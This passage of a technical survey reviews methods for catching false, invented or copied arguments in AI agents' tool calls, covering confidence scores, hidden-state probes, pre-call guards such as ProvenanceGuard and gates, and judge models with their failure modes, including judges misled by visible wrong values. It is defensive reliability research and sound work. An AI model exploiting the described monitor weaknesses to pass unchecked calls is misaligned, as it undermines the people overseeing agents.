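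Models do make mistakes when extracting values from the request, and Cheng and colleagues found that models got worse at this after being trained to imitate correct runs. FuncBenchGen leaves little room for such mistakes because it gives the starting values under the exact names that the functions use. Most other inputs have to come from an earlier call, which helps explain why dependency errors dominate its count. An agent that books hotels from ordinary requests could make a very different mix of errors.

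Cheng and colleagues also tested whether making calls in the right order is enough. They trained Qwen3-8B with a two-part reward. One part scored each call by its function, its arguments and whether it ran successfully. The other gave credit for a step only if every call it depended on came earlier. Before training, the model correctly completed 37.5% of the turns in 100 tasks, counting only turns before the first failure in each task.

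| Reward used in training | Turns completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Individual calls only | 32.2 |
| Order only | 37.5 |
| Both | 52.1 |

Rewarding only the order of calls brought no improvement, because a model that makes the right lookup still has to use the result correctly. The order score may also have given credit to some calls sent too early, because it compares only their positions in the sequence. A dependent call could earn credit by following its lookup in the same reply, before the lookup had returned a result.

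The model was trained on the same 100 tasks used to test it, so the rise to 52.1% is a best case. When Cheng and colleagues trained it on separate, artificially generated tasks, its score on the full benchmark rose only from 34.4% to 36.4%. The weaker Qwen2.5-7B gained more, from 13.4% to 27.1% in the best of several training setups.

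## Whether the model's confidence reveals a false value

An agent choosing between guessing a value and asking for it needs to estimate how likely the guess is to be wrong. One possible signal is the model's confidence, which software can often measure before the call runs. Confidence separates right calls from wrong ones better than chance, but it is less useful for ungrounded values, because a model can assign high confidence to a value that has no source. Copied samples are probably the hardest to catch this way.

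### Ways to measure confidence

The simplest measures use the probability that the model gave each token as it wrote the call. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole call. Their geometric mean gives an average that doesn't shrink just because the call is long. The same average works for a single field, as in *Native Association* (2026), where a model reads jersey numbers from images. For a field of *k* tokens, it is

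confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ)^(1/*k*)

Most of a tool call consists of brackets, quotation marks and names that the schema fixes, and the model gives each of them a probability close to 1. In an invented example, a call to `cancel_booking` has 20 tokens. Eighteen have a probability of 0.999, and the other two hold the digits of the booking number.

| Booking number | Its two tokens | Product, whole call | Average, whole call | Average, booking number only |
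|---|---|---|---|---|
| BK-77810, from the lookup | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| BK-10234, copied sample | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.997 | 0.98 |
| BK-88213, invented | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

The call with the invented number averages 0.92, and a 50-token call with the same two low-confidence tokens would average 0.97. The score for the invented booking number alone is clearly low. But none of the measures distinguishes the copied sample from the real number, because the model copies both from its context.

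The model's uncertainty may also appear in a token before the value. A field's score is the probability of its value given everything the model has already written, including any mistake. If the model was uncertain whether to look up the booking first, that uncertainty appears in the tool's name. Once it has written `cancel_booking` and "BK-", the sample booking number may be by far the most likely continuation.

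Constrained decoding distorts these scores. In the earlier `cabin` example, it raised the score for "economy" from 0.06 to 0.60. *Native Association* avoids this by running the finished text through the model again without the grammar and using the original probabilities.

Other measures don't need the probabilities of the call's tokens. Software can draw several calls for the same request and check whether they agree. Semantic entropy, one version of this, groups samples with the same meaning and calculates

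−Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of probability in group *c*. The result is zero if every sample falls into one group. A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or show it the call and measure the probability that it answers "True" when asked whether the call is right.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if calls with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group calls by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

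Suppose an agent makes ten calls and gets seven right. Its confidence is 0.95 for six calls, of which five are right, and 0.65 for the other four, of which two are right. Then

ECE = 0.6 × |0.83 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.65| = 0.07 + 0.06 = 0.13

AUROC measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct call has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table compares this score with two others for the same ten calls.

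| Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for six calls, 0.65 for four, as above | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 for every call | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 for each right call, 0.85 for each wrong one | 0.29 | 1 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, but it can't be used to separate right calls from wrong ones. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem, also using 70%. The score in the last row is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.9 would block every wrong call and no right ones.

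A developer can often repair calibration by checking how accurate past calls were at each confidence level and adjusting the scores to match. A correction that only stretches or compresses the scale doesn't change how the calls are ranked, so it can't fix a score that ranks them badly.

### Probabilities and repeated samples on BFCL

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) compared these measures on 1,000 BFCL requests. Of these, 400 offered one function and needed one call, and the rest offered several functions, needed several calls, or both. Eight open models with 0.5 billion to 12 billion parameters each wrote a main answer and ten random samples. The researchers left out answers that software could not parse and graded the others using BFCL's comparison with accepted answers. The table shows average AUROC over the eight models.

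| Measure | One function, one call | All 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Average token probability | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Least probable token | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Model's verdict on its own call | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Number of tokens | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The product did best, and it requires only the answer the model has already written. For calls of equal length, the product and the average rank calls in the same order, which helps explain why they nearly tie on the simplest requests. The product's lead on the full set may partly reflect length, since longer answers have more chances for error and each added token lowers the product.

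The average token probability badly overstated the models' accuracy. It was 0.97, but fewer than 90% of their answers were right. The probability of the least likely token was the best calibrated, with a smoothed expected calibration error of 0.075, compared with 0.147 for the product of the token probabilities. Ye and colleagues then dropped tokens that involve no real choice, such as an equals sign. This lowered the two errors to 0.053 and 0.091 but did not reliably improve the ranking across models.

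To see how useful an AUROC in this range is, they withheld the 30% of answers with the lowest confidence, measured by the product without those tokens. On requests that offered several functions and needed several calls, accuracy rose from 79% for all answers to 86% for those that remained. Out of 100 answers, this withholds about 11 wrong ones and 19 right ones, and lets about 10 wrong ones through. It could be useful if a person can review the withheld calls quickly, but it is far from reliable as a filter.

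All of these requests could be solved with the functions provided, so the models had less reason to invent a value than an agent with missing information. The scores also cover all kinds of wrong call, not only invented values. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) found that average token probability did better on larger models. On a set of BFCL requests that largely overlaps with the one above, its AUROC averaged 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for models with 70 billion. The results for the smaller models varied widely, and neither study includes the closed models that many companies use as agents.

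### When every sample agrees

Repeated sampling should work well on BK-88213 if the model is picking digits more or less at random, because the next sample will probably have a different number. It should fail on BK-10234. If the model writes that number with probability 0.98 each time, there is an 82% chance that all ten samples will contain it, in which case semantic entropy will be zero.

In Ye and colleagues' example of this failure, Qwen2.5-7B was asked for the value of a sculpture by Rodin, among other things, and added `year=1882` to its last call, although the function has no such argument. The model was slightly unsure about the name `year` and a few other tokens, including some punctuation, but every sample contained the same mistake. An ordinary schema check would have caught it. On average, the models' samples of function calls fell into 3.4 groups, compared with 6.4 when the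 same models answered general questions in plain language. With more random sampling, semantic entropy performed about as well as the product on requests that the functions could solve, but it took about ten times as much computation.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well confidence measures detect wrong answers to science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's main wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors varied between samples and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when they were self-consistent. The AUROC for token probability fell from 0.82 to 0.63. As models got larger, the varying errors became much rarer, but the self-consistent ones did not.

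Adding a second model improved detection, since different models rarely make the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. This may not hold for copied sample values, because two models given the same documentation could both copy BK-10234 from it.

### Signals from inside the model

A model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer, may contain information that its final probabilities do not. Subramani and colleagues tested this with a method called MICE. It works as follows:

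1. The model writes a tool call in the normal way.
2. Software converts the hidden states at every earlier layer into text, as if that layer were the last.
3. A separate language model measures how similar each of these texts is to the finished call.
4. A small classifier combines the similarities with the call's token probabilities and estimates the chance that the call is right.

The idea is that a call formed gradually across the model's layers may be more reliable than one that changes sharply in the last few. The researchers trained the classifier on 1,500 calls to 50 tools and tested it on 750 others. They counted a call as correct only if it exactly matched the reference.

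They also measured how useful the score would be to an agent. Running a right call earns 1 point, running a wrong one costs *L* points, and doing nothing earns zero. An agent with confidence *p* should therefore run the call when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > 0, or *p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

If a wrong call loses 9 points, the threshold is 0.9. Each cell in the table lists results for Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in that order.

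| Score | Smoothed ECE | Points per call, *L* = 1 | Points per call, *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.184 / 0.229 / 0.312 | 0.015 / −0.129 / −0.209 | −0.323 / −0.579 / −1.528 |
| The product, recalibrated on past calls | 0.041 / 0.050 / 0.036 | 0.033 / 0.017 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 / 0.000 |
| MICE, best version | 0.040 / 0.032 / 0.041 | 0.100 / 0.072 / 0.071 | 0.024 / 0.023 / 0.013 |

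Raw probabilities were dangerous when mistakes carried a high penalty, because the agent ran too many wrong calls. Recalibration removed the losses but brought no gain at the high threshold. MICE was no better calibrated overall than the recalibrated product of the probabilities, but unlike that product, it could pick out some calls worth running at that threshold.

That advantage is small in absolute terms. MICE earned 0.024 points per call at the high threshold. A perfect confidence score would earn as many points per call as the share of calls that were right, which was about 0.42 for Llama 3 8B, judging from the results when mistakes carried almost no penalty. On tools absent from its training data, MICE fell to about the level of the recalibrated product. It also needs access to hidden states, which companies with closed models don't normally provide.

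Yeats and colleagues used a simpler method, a linear probe, which classifies calls using a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's hidden state. It usually scored above 0.80 in AUROC and worked best in the middle to late layers. Wrong values were somewhat harder to detect than errors in general, and probes trained to detect them on one dataset scored only about 0.70 to 0.75 on another. When set to catch 90% of wrong calls, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls from the 70-billion-parameter models and 50% to 60% from the smaller ones.

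A model can also be confident in a call because it wrongly treats the tool as suitable. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for the area of a triangle when the only tool calculated body mass index. Gemma-3-4B called the tool anyway and entered the triangle's height as a person's height. With each measure set to block about 5% of necessary calls, the product of token probabilities stopped 22.9% of calls for which no tool was suitable, and semantic entropy stopped 20.6%. The paper's own method, which also uses the hidden state to estimate whether the tool applies, stopped 56.4%. These figures don't cover calls to the right tool with a wrong argument.

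### The Latent Critic

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) tests a method for detecting ungrounded arguments specifically. Its Latent Critic reads a model's hidden states while the model writes a call, then identifies any argument whose value the user never supplied.

To create examples, the researchers had a large model play a user who revealed a request bit by bit. The simulated user had the correct tool call and kept a list with a 1 for each argument it had already specified and a 0 for each of the others. Suppose the goal is to fly from Melbourne to Sydney on 26 March 2027, and the user begins, "I want to fly to Sydney". The list then has a 1 for the destination and a 0 for the departure city and the date. If the agent books at once and fills in a date, software marks the date as ungrounded, even if the guess is right.

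Some values can match the user's meaning without matching the list, so flagged values got a second check. Software cleared those that appeared word for word in the user's messages, and the large model that had played the user checked the rest. A person then corrected the labels for all the test calls. On familiar tasks, 35.0% of the calls had an ungrounded value. This isn't an estimate of how often this happens in real use, because the test data was deliberately missing a lot of information.

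The critic is an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. It processes the same tokens while the original model, whose weights don't change, writes the call. Software then adds a special token that prompts the adapter to write its verdict: the call is fine, the tool is wrong, or a named argument is ungrounded. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained the adapter only to write this verdict. They compared it with a separate judging model trained on the same examples, which received only text.

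The table gives AUROC for detecting ungrounded values. "Familiar" tasks resemble the training tasks but use different tools. "New" tasks come from ToolAlpaca, a separate collection based on real services.

| Model and detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: token entropy | 0.674 | 0.485 |
| Qwen3-4B: semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.460 |
| Qwen3-4B: linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 |
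| Qwen3-4B: separate judge | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-4B: Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B: linear probe | 0.833 | 0.514 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B: separate judge | 0.903 | 0.630 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B: Latent Critic | 0.926 | 0.649 |

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Neither token entropy nor semantic entropy did better than guessing on the new tasks. The model often gave made-up values a probability above 80% and sometimes gave low probabilities to values the user had supplied. Unlike the critic's test, the test for the entropy measures and the probe left out calls to the wrong tool. That probably made their task easier, so the critic's real lead may be larger.

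The critic worked well enough on Qwen3-4B to be useful. It caught 75.5% of the ungrounded calls on familiar tasks and 68.5% on new ones, with a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of the other calls. The linear probe caught 20.8% on familiar tasks at the same threshold. When the critic's warning named the argument, the share of correct values in the calls that ran rose from 49.7% to 69.8% on familiar tasks, and the agent supplied about as many of the needed values as before. A warning that didn't name the argument raised accuracy almost as much, but the agent supplied far fewer of the needed values.

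The paper presents the critic as a way to bring out the model's own uncertainty, but the critic may work more by checking whether the conversation contains a source for each value. The separate judge had no access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the call, and it still scored far above the probe. The timing also fits this explanation. On calls with an ungrounded value, the probability that the critic gave to "ungrounded" was 16% after the tool's name and 95% after the name of the unsupported argument. The model had not yet written a value to be uncertain about, but it was already clear that the user hadn't supplied one.

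The critic doesn't perform equally well everywhere. On the second model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, which specializes in tool calls, its score fell from 0.926 to 0.649 on the new tasks. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh say that the internal signal weakens when the model's output gets much worse. That can't be the whole explanation, because the separate judge's score fell just as far, and the judge never used this model's hidden states. The calls themselves must also have been harder to assess.

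The critic also sometimes missed values that were only partly grounded. If the user said "2 PM" and the tool needed a full date and time, the agent could take the time from the user and make up the date. A single score for the whole field does not separate the user's time from the invented date.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Models can be asked to state their confidence even when they are closed, but the evidence that this reveals false values is weak. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B for its confidence in its final answers. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in wrong answers was 0.88 without tools and 0.95 after training to use a search engine, although its accuracy rose from 15.5% to 43.1%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, training to use a code interpreter lowered average confidence in wrong answers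 from 0.97 to 0.87. Xuan and colleagues suggest that noisy search results inflate confidence, while clear feedback from running code limits it. They also trained search agents to state their confidence more accurately, which cut expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 68%. However, the model is small, and the scores apply to final answers rather than to individual arguments in tool calls.

*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) covers extracting fields from documents such as invoices, a task closer to filling in arguments. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.692. Token probabilities also failed when the source was misleading. If the scanning software had misread a number, the model could copy the wrong number with high confidence. A sample value in a schema could cause the same problem, since the model may assign high confidence to an accurate copy of text that is wrong for the task.

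It may help to ask the agent how clear the request is instead of how confident it is in its answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the agent to rate from 0 to 1 how much the user's goal leaves open, and to ask for clarification above a set threshold. If a user says "cancel my Friday flight", an agent could be certain that BK-10234 is a booking number and still recognize that the user never gave one.

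### Confidence in copied samples

None of these studies measures confidence in copied samples separately, though the Latent Critic data come closest. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that 51.1% of ungrounded values on familiar tasks, and 56.7% on new ones, appeared somewhere in the context. They attribute this to models piecing values together from unrelated fragments. Since their software had already cleared values that exactly matched the user's messages, some of the remaining values may have come from the tool descriptions. But looser matching or the human corrections could also explain the overlap, and the paper doesn't count copied samples.

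The critic might still catch copied samples fairly well, because its labels depend on whether the user supplied the information, and it seems to classify an argument before the value appears. Token probabilities and repeated sampling don't have these advantages.

Repeated sampling could be more useful if half of the runs showed a different sample value in the documentation, as in the test for copying described earlier. A real value from the user or a lookup would stay the same, while a copied one would change with the documentation. This would help most with a value such as "San Francisco", which could be either a copied sample or the city the user wants.

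## Checks that run before the call does

Software can also check a finished call without measuring the model's confidence. The program that runs the agent loop receives every call before the tool does, so it can inspect the arguments and block any call that fails a check. The model then gets an explanation instead of a result and can try again. The table applies five such checks to `booking_id`, from weakest to strongest.

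| Check | BK-10234 (copied sample) | BOOKING_ID_HERE (placeholder) | BK-88213 (invented) | Correct values it can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it text? | Passes | Passes | Passes | None |
| Is it "BK-" and five digits? | Passes | Blocked | Passes | Booking numbers in a newer format |
| Is it a known sample or placeholder? | Blocked | Blocked | Passes | A real value that equals one on the list |
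| Does the booking exist? | Blocked, unless it is a real booking | Blocked | Blocked, unless it happens to exist | A booking too new for the lookup to find |
| Is it in the user's messages or an earlier result? | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | In other arguments, defaults and inferred values |

All five checks let through a real number from the wrong record. Suppose `list_bookings` returns both the Friday flight and the train to Edinburgh, and the agent sends the train's number instead of the flight's. It passes because it has the right form, exists and came from an earlier result.

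### Form, placeholders and samples

Type checks can't catch any of the three false booking numbers, but they are fast and catch other faults in a call. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARC, an IBM component that begins with rules of this kind. If a date or an amount of money is correct but in the wrong format, SPARC can convert it, whereas plain validation would block it.

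A list of forbidden values, like the one that *CAST* gives its judge, can stop placeholders in fields that have no fixed pattern. But such a list needs exceptions. In one request that Ma and colleagues use, a user asks about someone's internships without naming an organization. The correct organization value is the schema's default, "Not specified", which a general placeholder filter could easily block.

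The judge in *CAST* also flags any missing argument, so an agent can neither leave out `notify_passenger`, which the schema makes optional, nor send a placeholder for it. This could push the agent to make up a value, as with the forms that gave models no way to decline.

To catch copied samples, a program needs a separate list of them for each argument. It can build the list from the schema's sample values, any sample calls and the text after "e.g." in a description. It should block a match only if neither the user nor an earlier result supplied the same value, because some users do want the weather in San Francisco. If the sample is an identifier that the server never issues, the program can always block it. Researchers don't seem to have measured how well such a filter works, but it targets example copying directly and takes almost no compute.

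### Whether the identifier exists

An existence check looks up a value before the call runs. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on coding agents, which often refer to files or program modules that don't exist. Its software works out what a proposed command assumes, such as "this file exists", and checks each assumption without changing anything. If it can't tell whether an assumption holds, it lets the command run.

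The test used 2,508 actions from failed runs. People had labeled 1,401 of them as relying on something missing or invalid. In the table, precision is the share of warnings that were right, and recall is the share of the 1,401 bad actions that the method caught.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the code for local errors only | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Flagging every assumption without looking it up | 0.58 | 0.98 |
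| Judging model (Qwen3.7 Plus) | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| StateMirror | 0.94 | 0.72 |

The lookup took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 14 to 18 seconds for the three judging models. Most of StateMirror's misses happened because it failed to work out what the command assumed, not because the lookup gave a wrong answer. Many of its false alarms involved files that the command itself or an earlier step had yet to create. A booking tool could have the same problem if one call makes a booking and the next changes it.

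The precision of 0.94 would probably be lower in ordinary use, because more than half of the test actions were bad. In an earlier set of runs that Shan and colleagues studied, only 8% of calls were bad. If StateMirror kept the same recall and falsely flagged the same share of good calls (5.8%), about half of its warnings would be wrong. This estimate is pessimistic because the good actions in the test had all looked like failures at first.

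StateMirror mostly catches calls that would have failed with an error anyway, so its main benefit is speed. On 79 tasks, its warnings cut running time by 16% and token use by 12%, while the agent solved about as many tasks as before. The gain for `cancel_booking` would be similarly modest, because a well-built server already rejects BK-88213. An existence check matters more for search tools that return an empty result when an identifier is wrong. A fixed list of valid values, as in *The Semantic Training Gap*, builds the same check into the schema.

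A record can exist without the agent being allowed to use it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes "gates", small functions that read the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, then allow or reject the call. A gate could stop an agent from cancelling a stranger's booking, but it doesn't read the user's request, so it could still let the agent cancel a train ticket the user wanted to keep. If a gate crashes, the call goes ahead, so that the crash doesn't block a good call. For a cancellation that can't be undone, a developer might prefer to block the call.

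### Searching for the source

The strongest of the five checks looks for the value in the user's messages and in earlier results. For example, Ma and colleagues' text-matching program first looks for an exact match, and it doesn't let 10 match part of 2010 or 10.5. If that fails, it ignores differences in capitals and spacing and compares dates, numbers and true-or-false values by meaning. It then compares the value with any default in the schema.

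Their data also allow an estimate of how such a check would perform on ComplexFuncBench, the travel benchmark, where the wrong values came from real models. Of 999 wrong values, 747 had no match, so a program that blocked every unmatched value would have caught 75% of the wrong ones. It would also have blocked 462 of the 1,639 correct values, or 28%. That is too many false alarms to use the rule on every argument, but a developer could apply it only to identifiers, which an agent should always copy. For high-impact tools, Wang and colleagues suggest a similar check that can require sensitive fields to come from trusted sources.

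The other 25% of the wrong values did match some text. An agent can copy a value from the wrong record, as in the Edinburgh example, but its own mistakes can also create a false match. If it sends BK-88213 and the server replies "BK-88213 not found", the invented number is now in both the call and the result. A search that counts either as a source will accept the same number on the next attempt. The program should therefore ignore the agent's earlier arguments and any result that only repeats them.

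*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps a separate store of verified information, rather than searching the conversation, and runs a tool only when the store meets that tool's conditions. For example, `cancel_booking` could require the store to contain a booking from a successful lookup. This would stop an agent from cancelling a booking without first calling `list_bookings`, whatever number it had written.

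The agent can also declare a source for each value. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which is meant to stop attackers from steering an agent, records which earlier calls contributed to each argument. If a declared source doesn't exist, the software labels it unknown and treats it as hostile. A declaration can cover an inferred value such as 2026-12-11, which a text search would miss, but something still has to check that the date follows from "Friday".

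### ProvenanceGuard

A language model can check inferences that text matching can't. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a system called ProvenanceGuard that checks each call in three stages:

1. It asks whether the tool suits the step that the agent is trying to complete.
2. It decides which arguments should come from the context and which the agent may compose, such as the text of an email. For each argument that should come from the context, it looks for evidence in the user's request or an earlier result. The value may follow indirectly, as $1,700 follows from two months' rent at $850 a month.
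3. It asks whether the context allows more than one reasonable action, without showing the model the proposed call. If it does, the system blocks the call so that the agent can ask the user.

The second stage should catch BK-10234, because tool documentation does not count as evidence. Applied strictly, the same rule would also block the default `true` for `notify_passenger`, unless the model classifies that value as one the agent may choose freely. ProvenanceGuard doesn't check tools that only look things up, so it would not have stopped the factory agent from searching for a station that did not exist.

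She and her colleagues ran ProvenanceGuard with 11 models and compared it with a single prompt that asked the same models to judge the call. A trace here is the record of one task.

| Traces | What the figure shows | Single prompt (%) | ProvenanceGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 with an unjustified action, Agent-SafetyBench | Missed | 44.3 | 2.1 |
| 62 with a wrong action, WorkBench | Missed | 32.4 | 18.7 |
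| 34 with no unjustified action, Agent-SafetyBench | Blocked | 10.9 | 14.5 |
| 326 that did the task correctly, in full or in part, WorkBench | Blocked | 31.2 | 13.0 |

Most of the requests behind the very low 2.1% left out necessary information, which the third stage is designed to detect. WorkBench is closer to the booking example, and its results depended heavily on the model. ProvenanceGuard missed 0.3% of the wrong traces with Gemini 3 Flash and 51% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The study doesn't report false arguments separately from wrong tools, so neither figure shows how often ProvenanceGuard catches invented identifiers. With only 34 justified traces, the rise from 10.9% to 14.5% could easily be chance.

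The system makes an average of 3.6 model calls per case, which costs about one cent. It also relies on the agent's own plan, which GPT-5 had to reconstruct for these tests. If the plan is wrong, a call that follows it can still pass.

SPARC also uses judging models to check whether the arguments are grounded, but its measured effect is small. With GPT-4o on a set of airline tasks, it raised the success rate from 47.0% to 48.5% and the share of tasks solved in all four attempts from 26% to 30%.

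### Judges that follow what they can see

All of these systems rely on a model being able to recognize a correct value. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma et al.) tested that ability in seven judges. Two of them, CLM and Jev, return only a probability. The other five are ordinary language models with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each judge received the request, the most recent calls and results, a description of one argument and a proposed value, and scored how likely the value was to be right.

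The researchers sorted values by how directly a judge could check them:

- visible values appear in the part of the conversation that the judge receives;
- history-only values appear in the full conversation but not in the judge's part, usually because the software cut each result to its first 1,000 characters;
- format values match some text after a change of format;
- default values come from the schema;
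- no-source values match none of these.

They set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of all correct values on a benchmark. They then measured how much less often it accepted correct values of one kind than correct visible values. The table gives that gap in percentage points for the most important kind on each benchmark.

| Judge | Defaults, FC-RewardBench | History-only, ComplexFuncBench | No-source, FinTrace |
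|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 31.9 | 66.6 | 28.3 |
| Jev | 20.3 | 59.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 76.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.4 | 74.9 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.0 | 57.1 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 56.0 | 23.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.5 | 80.5 | 32.5 |

The gap for history-only values is easy to understand, since the judge's input doesn't show where they came from. The gap for defaults is more surprising, because the software cut nothing on that benchmark and the schema shown to the judge stated the default. Defaults were also about as reliable as visible values, with 77% correct compared with 75%. On FinTrace, however, there was good reason to doubt the no-source values, because fewer than half of them were correct.

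A judge that can't see the source of a value should at least be unsure about it. To test this, the researchers moved 257 correct values out of users' requests and put each one in the results of an added earlier call, as one of eight entries. The request still identified the right entry by another detail. The right entry came second in one version, where the judge could see it, and last in the other, in the part cut from the judge's view. In both versions, the first entry held a wrong value.

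The four judges in this test had AUROCs of 0.92 to nearly 1 when the right entry was visible, but only 0.40 to 0.49 when it was hidden. When the hidden right value was compared only with the wrong value the judge could see, the AUROCs were 0.27 to 0.40, so the judges tended to score the visible wrong value higher.

Showing a judge where a value appears can make it more likely to accept a wrong one. In one test, four judges saw the text around each occurrence of 59 wrong values that appeared somewhere in the full history. Three of the judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of the values, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted two. A developer who combines a text search with a weak judge could therefore approve values copied from the wrong record.

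### A reference written in advance

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy called DEREF, in which another model reads the whole history and the schema, but not the proposed value. It writes a few sentences on what the value should be and where it comes from, or writes that the context doesn't determine it. The judge then reads this reference along with its usual input. In the Edinburgh example, the reference should contain the Friday flight's number, BK-77810, which would show that the train's number is wrong.

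On the test with hidden sources, DEREF raised all four judges to an AUROC of at least 0.98. Giving a judge the full history worked as well on that test for the three judges that could read it, but the reference was better on the ordinary benchmarks. The table shows Qwen3.8-27B's AUROC on ComplexFuncBench with different kinds of information.

| What the judge received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Usual shortened input | 0.79 |
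| Full history | 0.85 |
| Shortened input and passages found in the style of ProvenanceGuard | 0.88 |
| Shortened input and DEREF's reference | 0.95 |

In a ProvenanceGuard-style check, the model receives the proposed value before it looks for passages, so it may find text that seems to support a wrong value. When DEREF's model also received the proposed value, it accepted wrong values from ComplexFuncBench in 6.6% of cases instead of 1.1%.

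With DEREF, judges also accepted correct defaults more often. Qwen3.8-27B's acceptance rate for them rose from 51% to 73%. But judges that rely on the reference also make mistakes when it is wrong. When the researchers put a wrong value in the reference, acceptance of correct values on ComplexFuncBench and FC-RewardBench fell by 15 to 57 points, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points. They recommend sending high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that doesn't depend on the judge. The largest judge had 27 billion parameters, so stronger models may be harder to mislead.

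### Whether a judge would accept a copied sample

The study did not test copied samples, but the test with hidden sources suggests that a judge might prefer a sample to the real identifier. A judge that reads the tool's description can see the sample, BK-10234, while the real identifier, BK-77810, may be in a part of an earlier result that the software has cut.

By contrast, judges tended not to accept defaults, even though defaults are also visible in the schema. Perhaps judges give less weight to text in a schema than to text in the conversation. If so, they might reject copied samples for the same reason that they reject correct defaults, and a developer who got a judge to accept more defaults could make it accept more copied samples too.

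A reference written in advance should help, because it can state that the user never gave a booking number. However, the model that writes the reference also reads the schema and could mistake the sample booking number in it for the expected value. Researchers could test this by proposing BK-10234 to the same judge twice, once with that number as the schema's sample and once with a different sample.

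### Training data with a source for every argument

Developers can also apply the source rule during training, so that the agent sends fewer false values. *SAP* generates practice conversations in which every argument has a declared source. One model reads the tool documentation and plans the conversation, labeling each argument's source as the system's starting data, an earlier result, an earlier user message or a new value. A second model fills in the arguments and runs each call immediately, retrying only the calls that fail. If the plan says that `booking_id` comes from an earlier result, the second model has to find it in what `list_bookings` returned. A third model then writes the user's messages to fit the finished calls.

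When the planned source is unusable, the system records that and tries another value. It also makes harder versions of some conversations by removing a value from the user's message, so that the agent learns to ask for it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 of these conversations. The table gives the percentage of tasks it completed, and includes a version trained on the same amount of data without declared sources.

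| Test | Before training | With *SAP* | Without declared sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL multi-turn, average | 22.1 | 30.4 | 24.0 |
| BFCL, request lacks a value | 15.5 | 24.5 | 21.5 |
| BFCL, long context | 25.5 | 36.0 | 25.5 |
| τ²-bench, average | 32.2 | 35.1 | not reported |

The declared sources account for most of the gain on BFCL, and for all of it on tasks with a long context, where an agent must track values over many turns. The gain on τ²-bench is smaller. Both sets of scores may overstate the method's benefit, because the practice conversations used the benchmarks' own tools and simulators, though not their test tasks. The scores also measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much less often the model invented a value. *SAP* can't rule out invented values in its own training data, since an argument marked as a new value has no earlier source to check it against.

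## Whether these errors predict failure in long tasks

The checks described so far apply to one call at a time. If an early false argument made later failure more likely, a developer could treat it as a warning and pause the agent or bring in a person. Three claims could justify intervening this way, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A false argument causes later failure | One model attempts the same tasks with and without a false value that researchers have inserted |
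| A false argument is a sign of a weakness that also causes other errors | On the same task, a model's runs with an early false argument also go wrong later in ways that the false value can't explain |
| Models that send more false arguments are less reliable overall | A comparison of many models that takes their general capability into account |

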